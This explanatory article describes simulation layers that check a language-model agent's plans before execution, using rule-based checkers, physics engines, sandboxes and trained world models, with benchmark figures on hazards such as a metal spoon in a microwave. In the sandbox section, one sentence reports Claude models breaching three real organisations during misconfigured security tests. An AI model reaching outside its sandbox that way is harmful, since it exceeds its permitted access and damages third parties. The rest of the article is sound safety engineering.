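# Checking a Language Model's Plans in Simulation Before Acting

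## What is a simulation layer, and why put one behind a language model?

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more text. Developers now also use them to choose actions. The model reads a request and writes a list of steps, which other software or a robot carries out. A simulation layer checks the list before any of the steps are carried out. It predicts what they would do and uses that prediction to approve the plan, send it back for revision or reject it.

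### Basic terms

An *agent* is a language model that chooses actions for tools, software or a robot to carry out. A *plan* is the sequence of high-level actions that the agent proposes before any of them are carried out. A high-level action is a step like "put the bowl in the microwave", rather than the motor commands that move the robot's arm. A *state* describes the parts of the world that matter to the task at one moment, such as where the bowl is and whether the microwave is open or running. An *action* turns one state into the next.

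A *simulator* is any system that takes a state and an action and returns a predicted next state without acting on the real world. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of simulators that give their predictions as text, write this as

ŝₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ)

where s is the state, a the action and M the simulator, and the hat marks a prediction as opposed to a fact. M can be a set of hand-written rules, a physics program, a disposable copy of a computer system or a trained model. Only the trained kind is a *world model* in the narrow sense, although Li and colleagues use the term more widely and include program code.

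To simulate a whole plan, the simulator uses each predicted state as the starting point for the next action. A run through the whole plan is called a *rollout*. A *constraint* is a condition that must hold throughout the plan, whether or not the plan reaches its goal. For a plan of n actions, the goal applies only to the last predicted state, ŝₙ, while a constraint applies to every state from ŝ₁ to ŝₙ.

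### The loop, with a bowl of soup

Suppose someone asks a household robot to heat a bowl of soup that still has a metal spoon in it. The agent proposes six steps, and a simulator runs them.

| Step | Action | What the action requires | Predicted state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the microwave | Door closed, microwave off | Door open |
| 2 | Pick up the bowl | Gripper empty | Bowl in gripper, spoon in bowl |
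| 3 | Put the bowl in the microwave | Door open | Bowl and spoon inside |
| 4 | Close the door | Door open | Door closed |
| 5 | Run the microwave for two minutes | Door closed | Microwave running with metal inside |
| 6 | Open the door and take out the bowl | Microwave off again | Soup hot, bowl in gripper |

Each action's requirements are met when the plan reaches it, so a check for impossible steps alone passes the plan. A check on the goal also passes it, because the predicted result is hot soup. The error is in step 5, because metal in a running microwave can spark and start a fire. An error like this, which doesn't stop the plan but silently defeats its goal or causes damage, is called a *latent failure*.

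*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) includes this arrangement, a metal spoon inside an otherwise harmless bowl, in its set of household tests. Its simulator works on text descriptions and gives each action preconditions and effects, much as in the table. A separate safety module checks each action before it takes effect, then checks the final state after the plan. The plan never mentions the spoon, so such a simulator has to track which objects are inside others to catch the hazard. *SENTINEL* (2025) describes a similar task for a real robot arm, which had to heat corn in a microwave that already held a metal can. The arm could heat the corn without touching the can, but a safe plan had to remove the can first.

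The loop around the simulator has four stages. The model *proposes* a plan based on the request, a description of the state and a list of available actions. The simulator runs the plan and *predicts* the resulting states. A rule then *judges* those states against the goal and the constraints. If the simulator gives probabilities, the rule can require a preset minimum *predicted success*, which is the estimated probability that the plan reaches its goal without breaking a constraint. Finally, the system *acts* on the verdict. The simulation layer includes both the simulator and the rule, because the simulator only makes predictions.

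When the layer sends a plan back to the model, it should include what is wrong with the plan. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026), for example, the checker returned a verdict of unsafe, the name of the broken rule and a causal explanation (the microwave is on, it contains the pot, and the pot is metal). The model then revised its plan. In the soup case, the repair is one extra action, taking the spoon out of the bowl before step 3. The revised plan needs its own rollout because a repair can introduce a new fault. If the robot cannot remove the spoon, the layer refuses the plan and the agent can ask a person for help.

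### Why the model's own confidence is not enough

Asking a model whether its plan will work would take less computation than simulating the plan, but the answers can be overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after tasks, and found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77% success. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same overconfidence with three ways of eliciting confidence. The scores still helped to rank attempts by how promising they were, but a stated confidence of 90% did not correspond to a 90% success rate.

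Training can narrow this gap. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), agents practised in ALFWorld, a text version of household tasks, and received rewards for confidence that matched the outcome. Their calibration error, roughly the average difference between stated confidence and observed success rate, fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agents mostly learned which tasks they would fail. Telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task remained harder, and a check on plans has to make that distinction, for example between the soup plan with the spoon and the one without it.

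Models also don't reliably apply what they know about single steps when they write a full plan. In tests by Farag and colleagues, Qwen3-32B correctly judged whether a single action was safe 92.6% of the time, yet at best 51% of its full plans were free of hazards. Gemini-3-pro, given ordinary example plans and no safety advice, reached the goal in 93% of tasks but did so safely in only 36%. Adding safety guidelines and examples of careful plans raised its rate of safe success to 76%, and also telling it to look for hazards and revise added only two more points. The same instruction increased the share of GPT-5-mini's plans that were free of hazards from 61% to 70%, but so many plans stopped reaching the goal that its rate of safe success fell from 53% to 48%.

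*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in simulated kitchens. In a sample of 100 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a text description of the scene, identified 92% of hazards when asked about them but dealt with 60% when it had to act. All eleven models in the study recognised more hazards than they removed.

*LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of where plans go wrong. Its later revision tests seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.5, on a grid of cells with walls, doors and coloured objects. The prompt states every rule and every object's coordinates, so mistakes cannot be due to poor vision or missing facts. In one task, the model must produce a sequence of moves that reaches a red ball. In another, it is given the moves and must work out where the agent ends up.

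Success at planning fell steeply as problems required more moves. Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all problems that needed ten moves or fewer, 48% of those that needed 21 to 30, and 22% of those that needed more than 30. Accuracy at simulation fell much less. When given sequences of 26 moves or more, the same model named the correct final state 77% of the time, and Kimi-K2.5 did so 93% of the time.

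On the largest grids, Malek and colleagues also recorded how far into each failed plan the agent first ran into an occupied cell. The average was between 39% and 55% of the way through for the four stronger models, and 20% for Qwen2.5-72B, the weakest model measured. Kimi-K2.5 wrote one plan of 23 moves in which the first twelve worked as intended, but the thirteenth ran into a grey ball that the prompt had listed. The next eight repeated the same blocked move, and the agent finished eight cells from its target. About three in ten of Kimi-K2.5's failed plans missed the goal without ever hitting an obstacle.

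The models failed longer missions mostly because they left out subgoals. They had to break these missions into subgoals, such as "open the door" or "pick up the key", and none produced a complete list for any mission that needed ten or more. A helper program added the missing subgoals and logged them. The first missing subgoal was opening a door in at least 70% of cases for six of the seven models, and in 46% for Kimi-K2.5. The models tended to include the doors that the mission named and leave out the others on the route.

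A simulator with the right rules immediately finds these faults, which the models' own checking often missed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote out its search for obstacles, and on the largest grids its failed answers mentioned blocked cells about three times as often as its successful ones. The comparison between planning and prediction suggests that predicting the result of given moves is easier than choosing the moves, which is the main reason to separate the two. However, the two tasks used different grids, and the models ran at their default reasoning settings, so they might do better with more computation.

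*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) also supports this. It found that agents using web search became overconfident, while agents using tools such as code interpreters, which run what they are given and return a definite result, had confidence closer to their real accuracy.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Many actions can be checked by just trying them. If the robot puts the bowl on the wrong shelf, the mistake is visible and takes a few seconds to correct. Trying the action also shows its actual result, while a simulation may predict the wrong one. So when mistakes are easy to correct, there may be little reason to simulate.

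Testing a plan by executing it doesn't work when the result can't be undone, as with a burnt-out microwave, a sent payment or a deleted file with no backup. Only a prediction can show the outcome in time to change the decision. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that some early claims that language models could plan came from test worlds that were "forgiving and ergodic", meaning that the agent could always recover from a mistake.

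When a plan fails halfway through, its earlier steps have already taken effect. For example, a software agent might delete a set of old records in step 4 and discover in step 9 that the replacements won't load. A monitor that checked each step on its own might have allowed the deletion, since deleting old records is often reasonable. Simulating the whole plan could reveal the failure at step 9 before the agent begins step 1.

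### Where the idea comes from

Engineers used predictions to control machines long before language models existed. In model predictive control, which process industries such as oil refining adopted from the 1970s, a controller uses a mathematical model of the plant to predict how the plant would respond to different sequences of settings over a short period. It picks the best sequence, applies only the first move, measures the plant again and repeats. Control engineers also developed the run-time safety monitor, a simple program that needs rules only for what must not happen, not for how to do the job. It watches a more complicated controller and switches to a well-understood backup, or stops the machine, when the system nears a safety limit.

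In *Prospection* (2019), Paxton, Bisk and colleagues described a robot system that read a command such as "put the blue cube onto the yellow cube" and predicted up to five subgoals, along with an image of the scene after each. In simulated block stacking, it succeeded 77% of the time on commands in people's own words and 88% on unambiguous template sentences. A person could spot a misunderstanding in the predicted images before the arm moved, but nothing in the system stopped a bad plan. Paxton and colleagues suggested, as future work, having a user check the prediction and give final confirmation.

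In a 2024 proposal by Kambhampati and colleagues, a language model generates candidate plans, external critics test them, and their criticism becomes the model's next prompt. The feedback can range from "try again" to a list of everything wrong with the plan. Critics can be formal verifiers or simulators, and a plan is accepted only if every critic that checks correctness approves it. With a plan validator as critic, success in a block-stacking domain rose to 82% within 15 rounds. In a version of the same domain with disguised names, it reached only about 10% because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan, which the validator could not make up for.

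Their stronger claim, that language models cannot plan by themselves, now looks less convincing, given how reliably the better models in *LLM-BabyBench* solved short problems. An outside check is still useful as long as plans sometimes fail in ways that the model that wrote them does not detect.

### Neighbouring uses of a simulator

Model predictive control uses its model to search for a plan, comparing many possible actions and picking the one with the best predicted result. A simulation layer instead checks a finished plan and accepts or rejects it. The difference shrinks when rejected plans go back for revision, since ten rounds of revision amount to a search through ten candidates.

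Developers also use simulators to test an agent before release, and Li and colleagues treat evaluation environments separately from planning and verification during a task. *CAPSafe* and *LLM-BabyBench* are tests of this kind, and they report rates over many tasks. A robot maker who learns that Gemini-3-pro produced safe, successful plans in 36% of cases can conclude that the model needs supervision, but not whether a particular plan for making soup is safe. The same simulator can sometimes be used for both purposes. A test can run overnight on scenes whose designers have recorded every object, whereas a simulation layer has to check a plan while the user waits, using a description of a real kitchen that may leave out objects such as the spoon.

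## How do rule-based, physical and sandbox simulators check a plan?

The check that found the spoon error in the soup plan used a list of facts and a set of rules about what each action changes. Other simulators calculate how physical objects move, run a program that describes one domain, or carry out the plan on a disposable copy of the real system. People build these simulators from what they know about a domain, whereas a trained world model learns its predictions from data.

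### Facts, preconditions and effects

A symbolic simulator describes a state as a list of facts, such as "the microwave door is closed" and "the spoon is in the bowl". Usually, any fact not on the list counts as false. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, the facts it adds to or removes from the list. The scheme goes back to STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971. Many planners now use a later notation for the same idea, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

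Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, write one step of such a simulation as a function:

f(G, a) = effₐ(G) if preₐ(G) holds, and ⊥ otherwise

Here G is the current state, a is the action, and preₐ and effₐ are its preconditions and effects. The symbol ⊥ marks an invalid transition, meaning the action cannot happen in state G.

During a rollout, the simulator checks each action's preconditions against the current list of facts before applying its effects. If a precondition fails, the simulator reports the step and the missing fact, then stops because an impossible action has no next state. For example, if the robot never picked up the bowl, the simulator can't determine where the bowl will be after the robot puts it down.

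### The soup plan, state by state

For the soup plan, the first list contains eight facts: the door is closed, the microwave is off, the gripper is empty, the bowl is on the counter, the soup is in the bowl, the soup is cold, the spoon is in the bowl, and the spoon is metal. Step 5, running the microwave, takes two minutes, so it needs one set of effects for its start and another for its end.

| Step | Preconditions | Facts removed | Facts added |
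|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the microwave | Door closed, microwave off | Door closed | Door open |
| 2. Pick up the bowl | Gripper empty, bowl on counter | Gripper empty, bowl on counter | Bowl in gripper |
| 3. Put the bowl in the microwave | Bowl in gripper, door open | Bowl in gripper | Bowl in microwave, gripper empty |
| 4. Close the door | Door open | Door open | Door closed |
| 5. Run the microwave (start) | Door closed, microwave off | Microwave off | Microwave running |
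| 5. Run the microwave (end) | Microwave running | Microwave running, soup cold | Microwave off, soup hot |
| 6. Open the door and take out the bowl | Door closed, microwave off, bowl in microwave, gripper empty | Door closed, bowl in microwave, gripper empty | Door open, bowl in gripper |

Every precondition holds when the plan reaches it, and the final list contains hot soup. The two facts about the spoon stay on the list throughout, but no action tests them, so the simulator misses the hazard despite having all the information needed to find it.

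The missing rule is a constraint on outcomes that forbids any state in which the microwave is running with a metal object inside it. At the start of step 5, the list shows that the microwave is running, the bowl is in the microwave, the spoon is in the bowl and the spoon is metal, but not that the spoon is in the microwave. So the simulator also needs a rule that anything in a container is inside whatever holds that container. With both rules, the rollout shows a violation at the start of step 5.

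Whether a plan passes the constraint also depends on how finely the simulator divides time. If it records a single state after step 5, with the microwave off and the soup hot, no state in the rollout shows the microwave running, so the plan passes. The plan also passes if the simulator checks only the final state, unless step 5 leaves a lasting effect such as "microwave damaged".

A designer could instead make "no metal inside" a precondition of running the microwave, and the ordinary precondition check would catch the spoon. Someone still has to think of the hazard beforehand. A constraint has the advantage of applying to every action that could start the microwave, including actions added later.

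Precondition checks are still useful for testing the repair. Suppose moving the spoon to the counter requires an empty gripper. If the agent inserts this action between steps 2 and 3, the simulator stops the plan there because the gripper is holding the bowl. If the agent inserts it before step 2 instead, the action works and the rest of the plan passes.

### Blocking and repairing plans with rules

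In *SAGE*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) wrote a precondition checker in only about 250 lines of Python for AI2-THOR, a simulated home where agents find, move and operate household objects. The checker tracks five kinds of fact, including where the robot has arrived, what it has found and what it is holding. The robot can pick up an object only if it has found the object and has an empty hand, and it can put something into a container only if the container is open. When an action breaks a rule, the checker returns a named reason, and the language model rewrites the remaining steps of the current subgoal instead of the whole plan.

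Across four models and 38 tasks, the checker blocked 206 actions that violated a precondition. Bui and colleagues measured the checker's effect by the share of each plan's steps that AI2-THOR accepted, a signal the checker never receives. This share rose by 0.107 for a planner that wrote its plan in a single call. It rose by between 0.016 and 0.081 for three planners that already reasoned in steps or broke the task into parts, and none of these gains was statistically significant. They describe the checker as a safety layer for planners that have no other check, and state that they do not claim a general gain in accuracy.

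The paper also calls the blocked actions unsafe, but most rules of this kind describe actions that would fail, such as picking up an object before finding it, so the count of 206 blocked actions overstates how many accidents the checker prevented. A separate test on 305 tasks in VirtualHome, another simulated household, used a scoring program from other researchers. The checker raised the share of executable plans by about 3.6 points for the two smaller models and lowered it by 1.5 points for the largest. It did not change how often plans were correct.

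Wang and colleagues' system, GAVEL, also repairs plans. It represents the state as a graph of rooms, objects and the robot, linked by relations such as "inside", "on top of" and "near". The robot has nine actions, with four types of precondition: the robot must be near the target, the target must support the action, the gripper must be free or full as required, and any enclosing container must be open.

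Many violations imply their own correction. If the plan is to grasp a potato in a closed fridge, GAVEL inserts two actions, going to the fridge and opening it, without calling the language model again. It then reruns the plan, because the insertion may cause another violation, and it stops if a repair leads back to a version it has already tried. Only problems that the rules cannot fix go back to the model, with a description of what went wrong. Wang and colleagues compared these two ways of repairing plans on 100 household tasks that needed 12 actions on average:

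| Treatment of the plan | Success with Qwen3-4B | Success with Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out as written | 21.8% | 41.2% |
| Violations returned to the model | 55.4% | 76.4% |
| Repaired by rule only | 67.7% | 76.2% |
| Repaired by rule, the rest returned to the model | 88.8% | 91.8% |

Larger models also benefited. On 100 instructions that each combined two to five tasks, GAVEL raised the success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol from 24.6% to 99.2% and that of Claude Sonnet 5 from 38.6% to 99.4%. The check added at most 0.2 seconds to the average planning time of these two models. But rules could not replace the language model. A planner that worked only from the difference between the current graph and the goal graph completed 60.2% of 500 such instructions. It failed on every instruction that required running an appliance, because nothing in the graph links washing a plate to a dishwasher.

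These success rates are high partly because the checker and the test share most of their rules. The program that scored the plans implements the same nine actions at the same symbolic level, so a score of 99% shows that the plans obeyed the checker's rules, but not that a robot arm could carry them out. GAVEL also judges a plan against goals that another trained model extracts from the instruction, so it can approve a plan for the wrong task if the system misreads the instruction. Of the 38 failures that remained in one experiment, 21 came from errors in identifying the objects in the instruction and only five from plans that could not be executed.

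Both systems would probably fail to flag the spoon. SAGE's five kinds of fact don't include what an object is made of, and GAVEL's safety rules don't cover metal. GAVEL's rules do require the robot to close the containers it opens and switch off dangerous appliances, so they would flag the microwave door that the soup plan leaves open at the end.

### When the world moves after the check

In a household with one robot, the facts mostly stay true between the check and the action. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a less stable setting, a public online world where tens of thousands of language-model agents work, study, produce goods and trade. Before an agent acts, a simulator runs through its planned actions and applies the same tests as the platform. The agent needs enough energy, materials and money, and some jobs require a certain level of education. The simulator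 returns the first step that fails. Simple repairs are tried first, such as adding a meal or sleep, buying less, or acquiring a missing ingredient. If these don't work, the agent tries to adapt a solution from its recent experience, and it makes a new plan only if that also fails.

Fan and colleagues audited 10,149 plans from controlled runs with 80 agents. The simulator changed between 91% and 100% of them, depending on the task, mostly by inserting extra actions. In the narrowest task, making computer chips as efficiently as possible, the typical approved plan was more than five times as long as the original and kept only 40% of the original's actions. Even after these repairs, agents completed only 74% of approved actions in an open-ended exploration task and 37% in chip production before they had to correct or replace the plan.

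Fan and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to changes in the shared world after the check. The market shows how this happens. Each good has a pool of stock S and a pool of currency C, and the product S × C = k stays constant. Buying b units therefore costs

k / (S − b) − C

Suppose a pool holds 100 units and 1,000 coins, so their product, k, is 100,000. Buying 20 units costs 100,000/80 − 1,000 = 250 coins, and the simulator approves the purchase for an agent with 300 coins. If another agent buys 10 units first, the pool holds 90 units and about 1,111 coins. Buying 20 units now costs about 317 coins, so the purchase fails. The simulator used the correct formula but applied it to the pool's balances at planning time.

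The audit shows what the simulator does to plans, but not how much it helps. Fan and colleagues compared versions of the agent with and without parts of its planner, and all of them included the simulator.

### What a list of facts costs and leaves out

Checking a plan against symbolic rules takes almost no computing time. Bui and colleagues measured 0.008 milliseconds per plan on the kind of small computer that robots carry. Writing the rules and keeping them current takes more effort, because someone has to list every action with its preconditions and effects, and revise the list when the robot gets a new tool or the software gets a new function.

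Some of this work can be automated. A program by Bui and colleagues used logs of which actions succeeded in which states to recover 14 of the 16 hand-written rules in the original simulated homes and 13 of 16 in homes it had not seen. Such logs can show why an action fails, but they are less useful for identifying hazards, because an action that succeeds and causes harm later is logged as a success.

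A list of facts also has no natural way to represent uncertainty. The robot may know that there is a mug somewhere without knowing which room it is in. GAVEL adds a probability for each room. In a test of 832 queries, its most likely room was correct only 47% of the time, so a simulator that recorded that room as a fact would have been wrong 53% of the time. The list leaves out geometry too, so a simulator may accept "The bowl is in the microwave" as a valid effect of step 3 even if the bowl is too wide for the door.

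### Latent failures in a simulated kitchen

Most failures these checkers find would also have shown up during execution, because the next action would have been impossible. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) introduces a kitchen simulator to look for latent failures, which violate no precondition. Some latent failures are reversible, like forgetting the salt in a soup. Others can't be undone. For example, if a robot cuts raw chicken on a board and then cuts salad vegetables on it without washing it, the salad stays contaminated even if the robot washes the board afterwards.

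Their simulator has 77 actions and 262 objects, which they took from online cooking instructions. GPT-5.4 drafted the definitions and people corrected them. It checks a plan in two phases:

1. It goes through the plan step by step and tests preconditions. A violation goes on a list, and the run continues so that later failures also count. Meanwhile the simulator tracks changes that no precondition mentions. Raw meat makes a surface contaminated, and the surface contaminates the next food that touches it.
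2. After the last step, it inspects the final state for contaminated, uncooked or unwashed food and for appliances that are still on.

This final inspection can detect contamination because food stays marked as contaminated until it is cooked or served. It would miss the spoon because the rules don't record damage to the microwave.

Lu and colleagues tested six models on 100 cooking tasks that needed about 27 actions on average. No model produced error-free plans more than 17% of the time, and the average was about 7%. Between 29% and 56% of plans contained a latent failure, depending on the model. The most common type was losing track of a condition that spreads by contact, as with the cutting board. Models also skipped precautions that recipes leave unstated, such as washing a dirty eggshell, and left ovens on after the dish was ready.

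The test also included a prompt called counterfactual foresight. Before writing each action, the model had to work out the current state, check the preconditions, predict the effects, look for hazards and revise the action if it found a problem. This prompt used no outside simulator, so it measures how well a model can simulate its own plan when told to.

| Model | Error-free plans | Error-free with foresight | Latent failures per plan | Latent failures with foresight |
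|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 54% | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 52% | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 24% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1% | 26% | 1.66 | 1.23 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1% | 1% | 1.73 | 1.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 1.09 | 0.92 |

The two largest improvements, for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, may be partly due to extra computation rather than the prompt. In the foresight runs, Lu and colleagues also raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to high and switched on extended thinking for Claude Opus 4.6. Settings stayed the same for the other four models, whose latent failures fell by 16% to 26%.

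Lu and colleagues then split the foresight prompt into two parts and tested each separately with GPT-5.4. Asking the model only to track the state cut immediate failures, which block an action, from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan, but left latent failures about the same, at 1.13. Asking it only to look for hazards halved latent failures to 0.55 and barely affected immediate ones.

Lu and colleagues also tested feedback that revealed only impossible actions. GPT-5.4 acted one step at a time using ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning with observations, and the simulator reported the state after each action. Immediate failures fell to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures, which the feedback did not reveal, rose from 1.11 to 1.98. Lu and colleagues suggest that the additional actions during replanning created more opportunities for contamination. They did not test giving the model the findings of the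 final inspection before it acts.

### Physics engines and digital twins

A physics engine represents objects by their shape, mass, position and speed. It advances time in small steps, often thousandths of a second, and calculates forces, contacts and movements at each step. It can therefore find faults that a list of facts cannot express, such as the arm being too short to reach the back of the microwave, the elbow hitting the open door, or the bowl tipping and spilling. A digital twin is a simulation of one particular machine or building that its operators keep up to date with measurements from the original.

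A standard engine for solid objects would still miss the sparks, because it calculates motion and contact, not electromagnetic effects. The designer has to add separate rules for such hazards. The engine also needs a model of every object, including its weight and friction, which may not have been measured. This can be manageable in a factory cell, since engineers often have drawings of the equipment. In a home, someone would have to update the model whenever a person buys a bowl or moves a chair.

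Physical simulation can also be slow. Wang and colleagues report that one plan took about 17 minutes in OmniGibson, a detailed household simulator, and about one second in their simplified version. Ten rounds of revision in OmniGibson would take almost three hours. Both simulators gave the same outcome on all 100 single tasks, which suggests that the simplified version is enough for checking the logic of a plan. The comparison provides little evidence about reaching and collisions, because both simulators treated handling objects as symbolic actions in the test. It therefore makes sense to check plans against the rules first and run the physics only on those that pass.

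Simulation can also correct the rules. Kienle, Arenz and colleagues (2025), in *LODGE*, start with a robot that has a set of ready-made skills and a language model that writes the preconditions and effects itself. The model proposes a plan, splits large actions into smaller ones and assigns each small action to a skill. The system then checks each small action in simulation:

1. It tests whether the preconditions hold in the simulated state.
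2. It runs the skill and looks for an error message.
3. It compares the facts that changed with the effects that the model wrote down.

When something doesn't match, the system calls the language model again to decide whether the fault is in the definition of an action or in the choice of skill. It then goes back to where the fault entered, removes the faulty part and asks for a new version. For example, the model may write that the only effect of picking up an object is that the robot now holds it, but in the simulation the gripper also closes and a drawer ends up open. If the next action needs an open gripper, the plan is valid under the written rules but fails in practice until the system adds the missing effects.

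On two sets of planning problems whose solutions average 23 skills, Kienle and colleagues report that their method solved 20 of 21 logistics tasks and 13 of 24 household tasks. GPT-4.1-mini without simulation solved one logistics task and three household tasks. With simulator feedback but no learned rules, the same model solved 17 logistics tasks and 13 household tasks, so most of the improvement came from running plans in the simulator. The learned rules add a description of the domain that later tasks can reuse, which reduced the text the model had to process.

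These figures come from problems that already suit symbolic planning. For a more realistic robot task, assembling a lamp, Kienle and colleagues describe one worked example and give no success rate. Comparing effects matters more in that task because basic robot skills often finish without an error even when they achieve nothing, as when a gripper closes on air. The system can compare only facts that a program can read from the simulation. If the model invents a new kind of fact, no program exists to read it, so the fact's definition goes unchecked.

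### Simulators written as program code

Adding and removing facts is awkward when a plan depends on quantities, such as stock levels, prices, queues or deadlines. A code world model handles these with an ordinary program that calculates the next state from the current state and an action. The market formula above is a small example. Programmers can write the code, or a language model can write it from a description of the rules.

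Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) use the second method in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*. A language model writes the program, and their system accepts it only if it has the right form and runs on a set of test cases without breaking stated conditions, such as a stock level never falling below zero. A second model can also compare the program with the rules. On three small worlds with known answers, accepted programs predicted all 24 test runs of 20 steps exactly, while a language model that predicted each next state directly made at least one mistake in every run.

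The accepted program follows its rules without random errors, even during a long run. If the rules are wrong, it repeats the error every time. Schwoebel and colleagues say their checks do not prove that a program matches the real domain. When a weak language model wrote the programs, the checks accepted all of them, although none reproduced every branch of the true rules. Their preprint, from a team led by the software company Quome, uses the programs mainly to produce training data, so its main results do not measure how well the programs screen plans.

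These programs suit domains that people can specify in words and numbers, such as inventories, schedules and negotiations. A robot that starts from camera images can use them only if another system first turns the images into named quantities. The programs need little computing power to run, and writing them takes fairly little effort when a language model does it. A person who understands the domain still has to supply the rules and conditions, and notice when a price list or regulation changes.

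### Rehearsal on a copy of the real system

Unlike a kitchen robot, a software agent can try its plan on a copy of the real system, because software is easy to copy. Engineers can put copies of the relevant files, programs and databases in a sandbox, which is an isolated, disposable environment, and run the plan there first. The simulation layer compares the copy before and after the run, checks the result against the goal and the constraints, and deletes the copy. If the result is acceptable, the plan runs on the real system.

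The agent that deletes old records in step 4 finds in step 9 that the replacements won't load. A rule-based simulator would catch this only if someone had written a rule about file formats. In a sandbox rehearsal, the real loading program runs on the real replacement files and fails with the actual error message while the original records are still in place. Nobody has to describe how the software behaves, but people still have to write the constraints, because a plan that deletes too many records may run without any error.

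Program repair already works this way. In one of the worlds that Schwoebel and colleagues built, the action is to submit a correction to a faulty program, and the next state comes from running the corrected program in a sandbox. One set of tests checks that the fault has gone, and another checks that what worked before still works. A time limit stops corrections that would run forever. Messages from failed tests become part of the state for the next attempt.

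Copying a configuration file is nearly instant, but copying a company's main database may take a lot of storage and time. The copy may contain personal data that needs the same protection as the original. Someone also has to keep it current, because a rehearsal on last month's records can miss a problem in today's. A single rehearsal usually leaves out the other users who will be changing the same records when the plan runs for real, which is also a weakness of the market simulation in AIvilization.

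The sandbox must also have a closed network and credentials that work nowhere else. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. But isolation limits what a rehearsal can predict, because the agent can send payments and emails only to stand-ins for the bank and the mail server. These steps again depend on hand-written rules, and if the stand-in bank accepts every payment, the agent won't learn that the real bank would refuse one.

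## How does a trained world model check an action?

A trained world model learns from recorded transitions to predict what an action will do. Each record holds a state, an action and the state that followed. After training on enough records, the model can also predict the results of actions in situations that the records don't contain. This helps when an agent uses another company's online shop. The owner won't provide a copy to run in a sandbox, and no one can write a rule-based simulator that covers everything that may appear on the shop's pages.

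### Next-state prediction

Language models normally learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Developers can turn such a model into a world model by writing out an interaction as a dialogue, in which the agent's actions alternate with the environment's responses, and training the model to produce the next response. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), several of whom later wrote the survey of text simulators, did this for five text environments in *From Word to World*. Their world model, W, has the form

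(ŝₙ, r̂ₙ) = W(s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₙ₋₁, sₙ₋₁, aₙ)

Here s₀ is the starting state, sᵢ is the state after action aᵢ, and aₙ is the action to check. The model returns the predicted next state, ŝₙ, and a predicted reward, r̂ₙ, which is 1 if the task has succeeded at that point and 0 otherwise. A 0 can mean that the task has failed or that it is unfinished. The input includes the whole history because a single observation leaves things out. If the agent opened a drawer three steps ago and walked away, the latest observation no longer includes the drawer.

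In one example from ALFWorld, the household game, the agent has to put a pillow on an armchair. For the action "go to bed 1", the world model predicted that the agent would arrive at the bed and see a book, a laptop and two pillows, exactly as in the real game. For "take pillow 1", it predicted "Nothing happens", because the game accepts the command only if it also names the place, as in "take pillow 1 from bed 1". The model learned this precondition from transcripts of both failed and successful attempts, without a programmer specifying it.

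The model could list the objects on the bed because Li and colleagues gave it a full description of the starting room, including the contents of closed cupboards, which the agent could not see. In SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, the description also listed the subgoals the game uses to score the task. A robot in a real kitchen would have no such description, so its world model would have to guess what is in a closed cupboard.

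### The whole state or only the change

A world model can predict the complete next state or only what the action changes. The symbolic simulators described earlier predict only the changes, by adding and removing facts. In their survey, Li and colleagues recommend predicting complete states for environments with short observations, such as text games, and only the changes for web pages. A web page can run to thousands of tokens, and one click usually alters a handful of elements, so a model that rewrites the whole page mostly copies unchanged content.

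A model that rewrites the whole state has to copy the spoon in the soup into every new description, and if it leaves the spoon out once, the hazard disappears from the predicted state. A model that predicts only changes might correctly report that the microwave is now running without mentioning the spoon, so the checker has to combine this change with the earlier state. DynaWeb, a web system that the survey describes, reconstructs each new page by applying the predicted change to the previous page.

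Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, introduced an early web agent that worked with descriptions of changes. Their system, WebDreamer, used GPT-4o without further training for every part of the check:

1. It proposed several actions for the current page and dropped the irrelevant ones.
2. It described briefly what each remaining action would change.
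3. It scored each imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and averaged the scores over several attempts.
4. It executed the action with the highest average, looked at the real page and started again.

WebDreamer worked best when it looked one step ahead. On VisualWebArena, a set of copied websites for testing, it completed 23.6% of tasks, compared with 17.6% for an agent that acted without simulating. An agent that tried actions in the copied sites and reset them afterwards completed 26.2%, but took about four to five times as long as WebDreamer. Resetting isn't possible on live websites, where WebDreamer raised the success rate from 26% to 37% on a sample of 100 tasks.

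WebDreamer executes the highest-scoring action even when every score is 0, so it has no way to reject all the actions it considers. Gu and colleagues cite placing an order and changing privacy settings as actions that a web agent can't easily undo. Their main results cover task success and speed, not how many hard-to-undo mistakes the simulation prevented.

### Prompting a general model or fine-tuning a small one

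WebDreamer uses GPT-4o as a prompted world model. The developer describes the situation, perhaps adds a few examples, and relies on what the model already knows. A developer can instead fine-tune an existing model, training it further on transitions from the target environment. *From Word to World* compares the two approaches on the same test.

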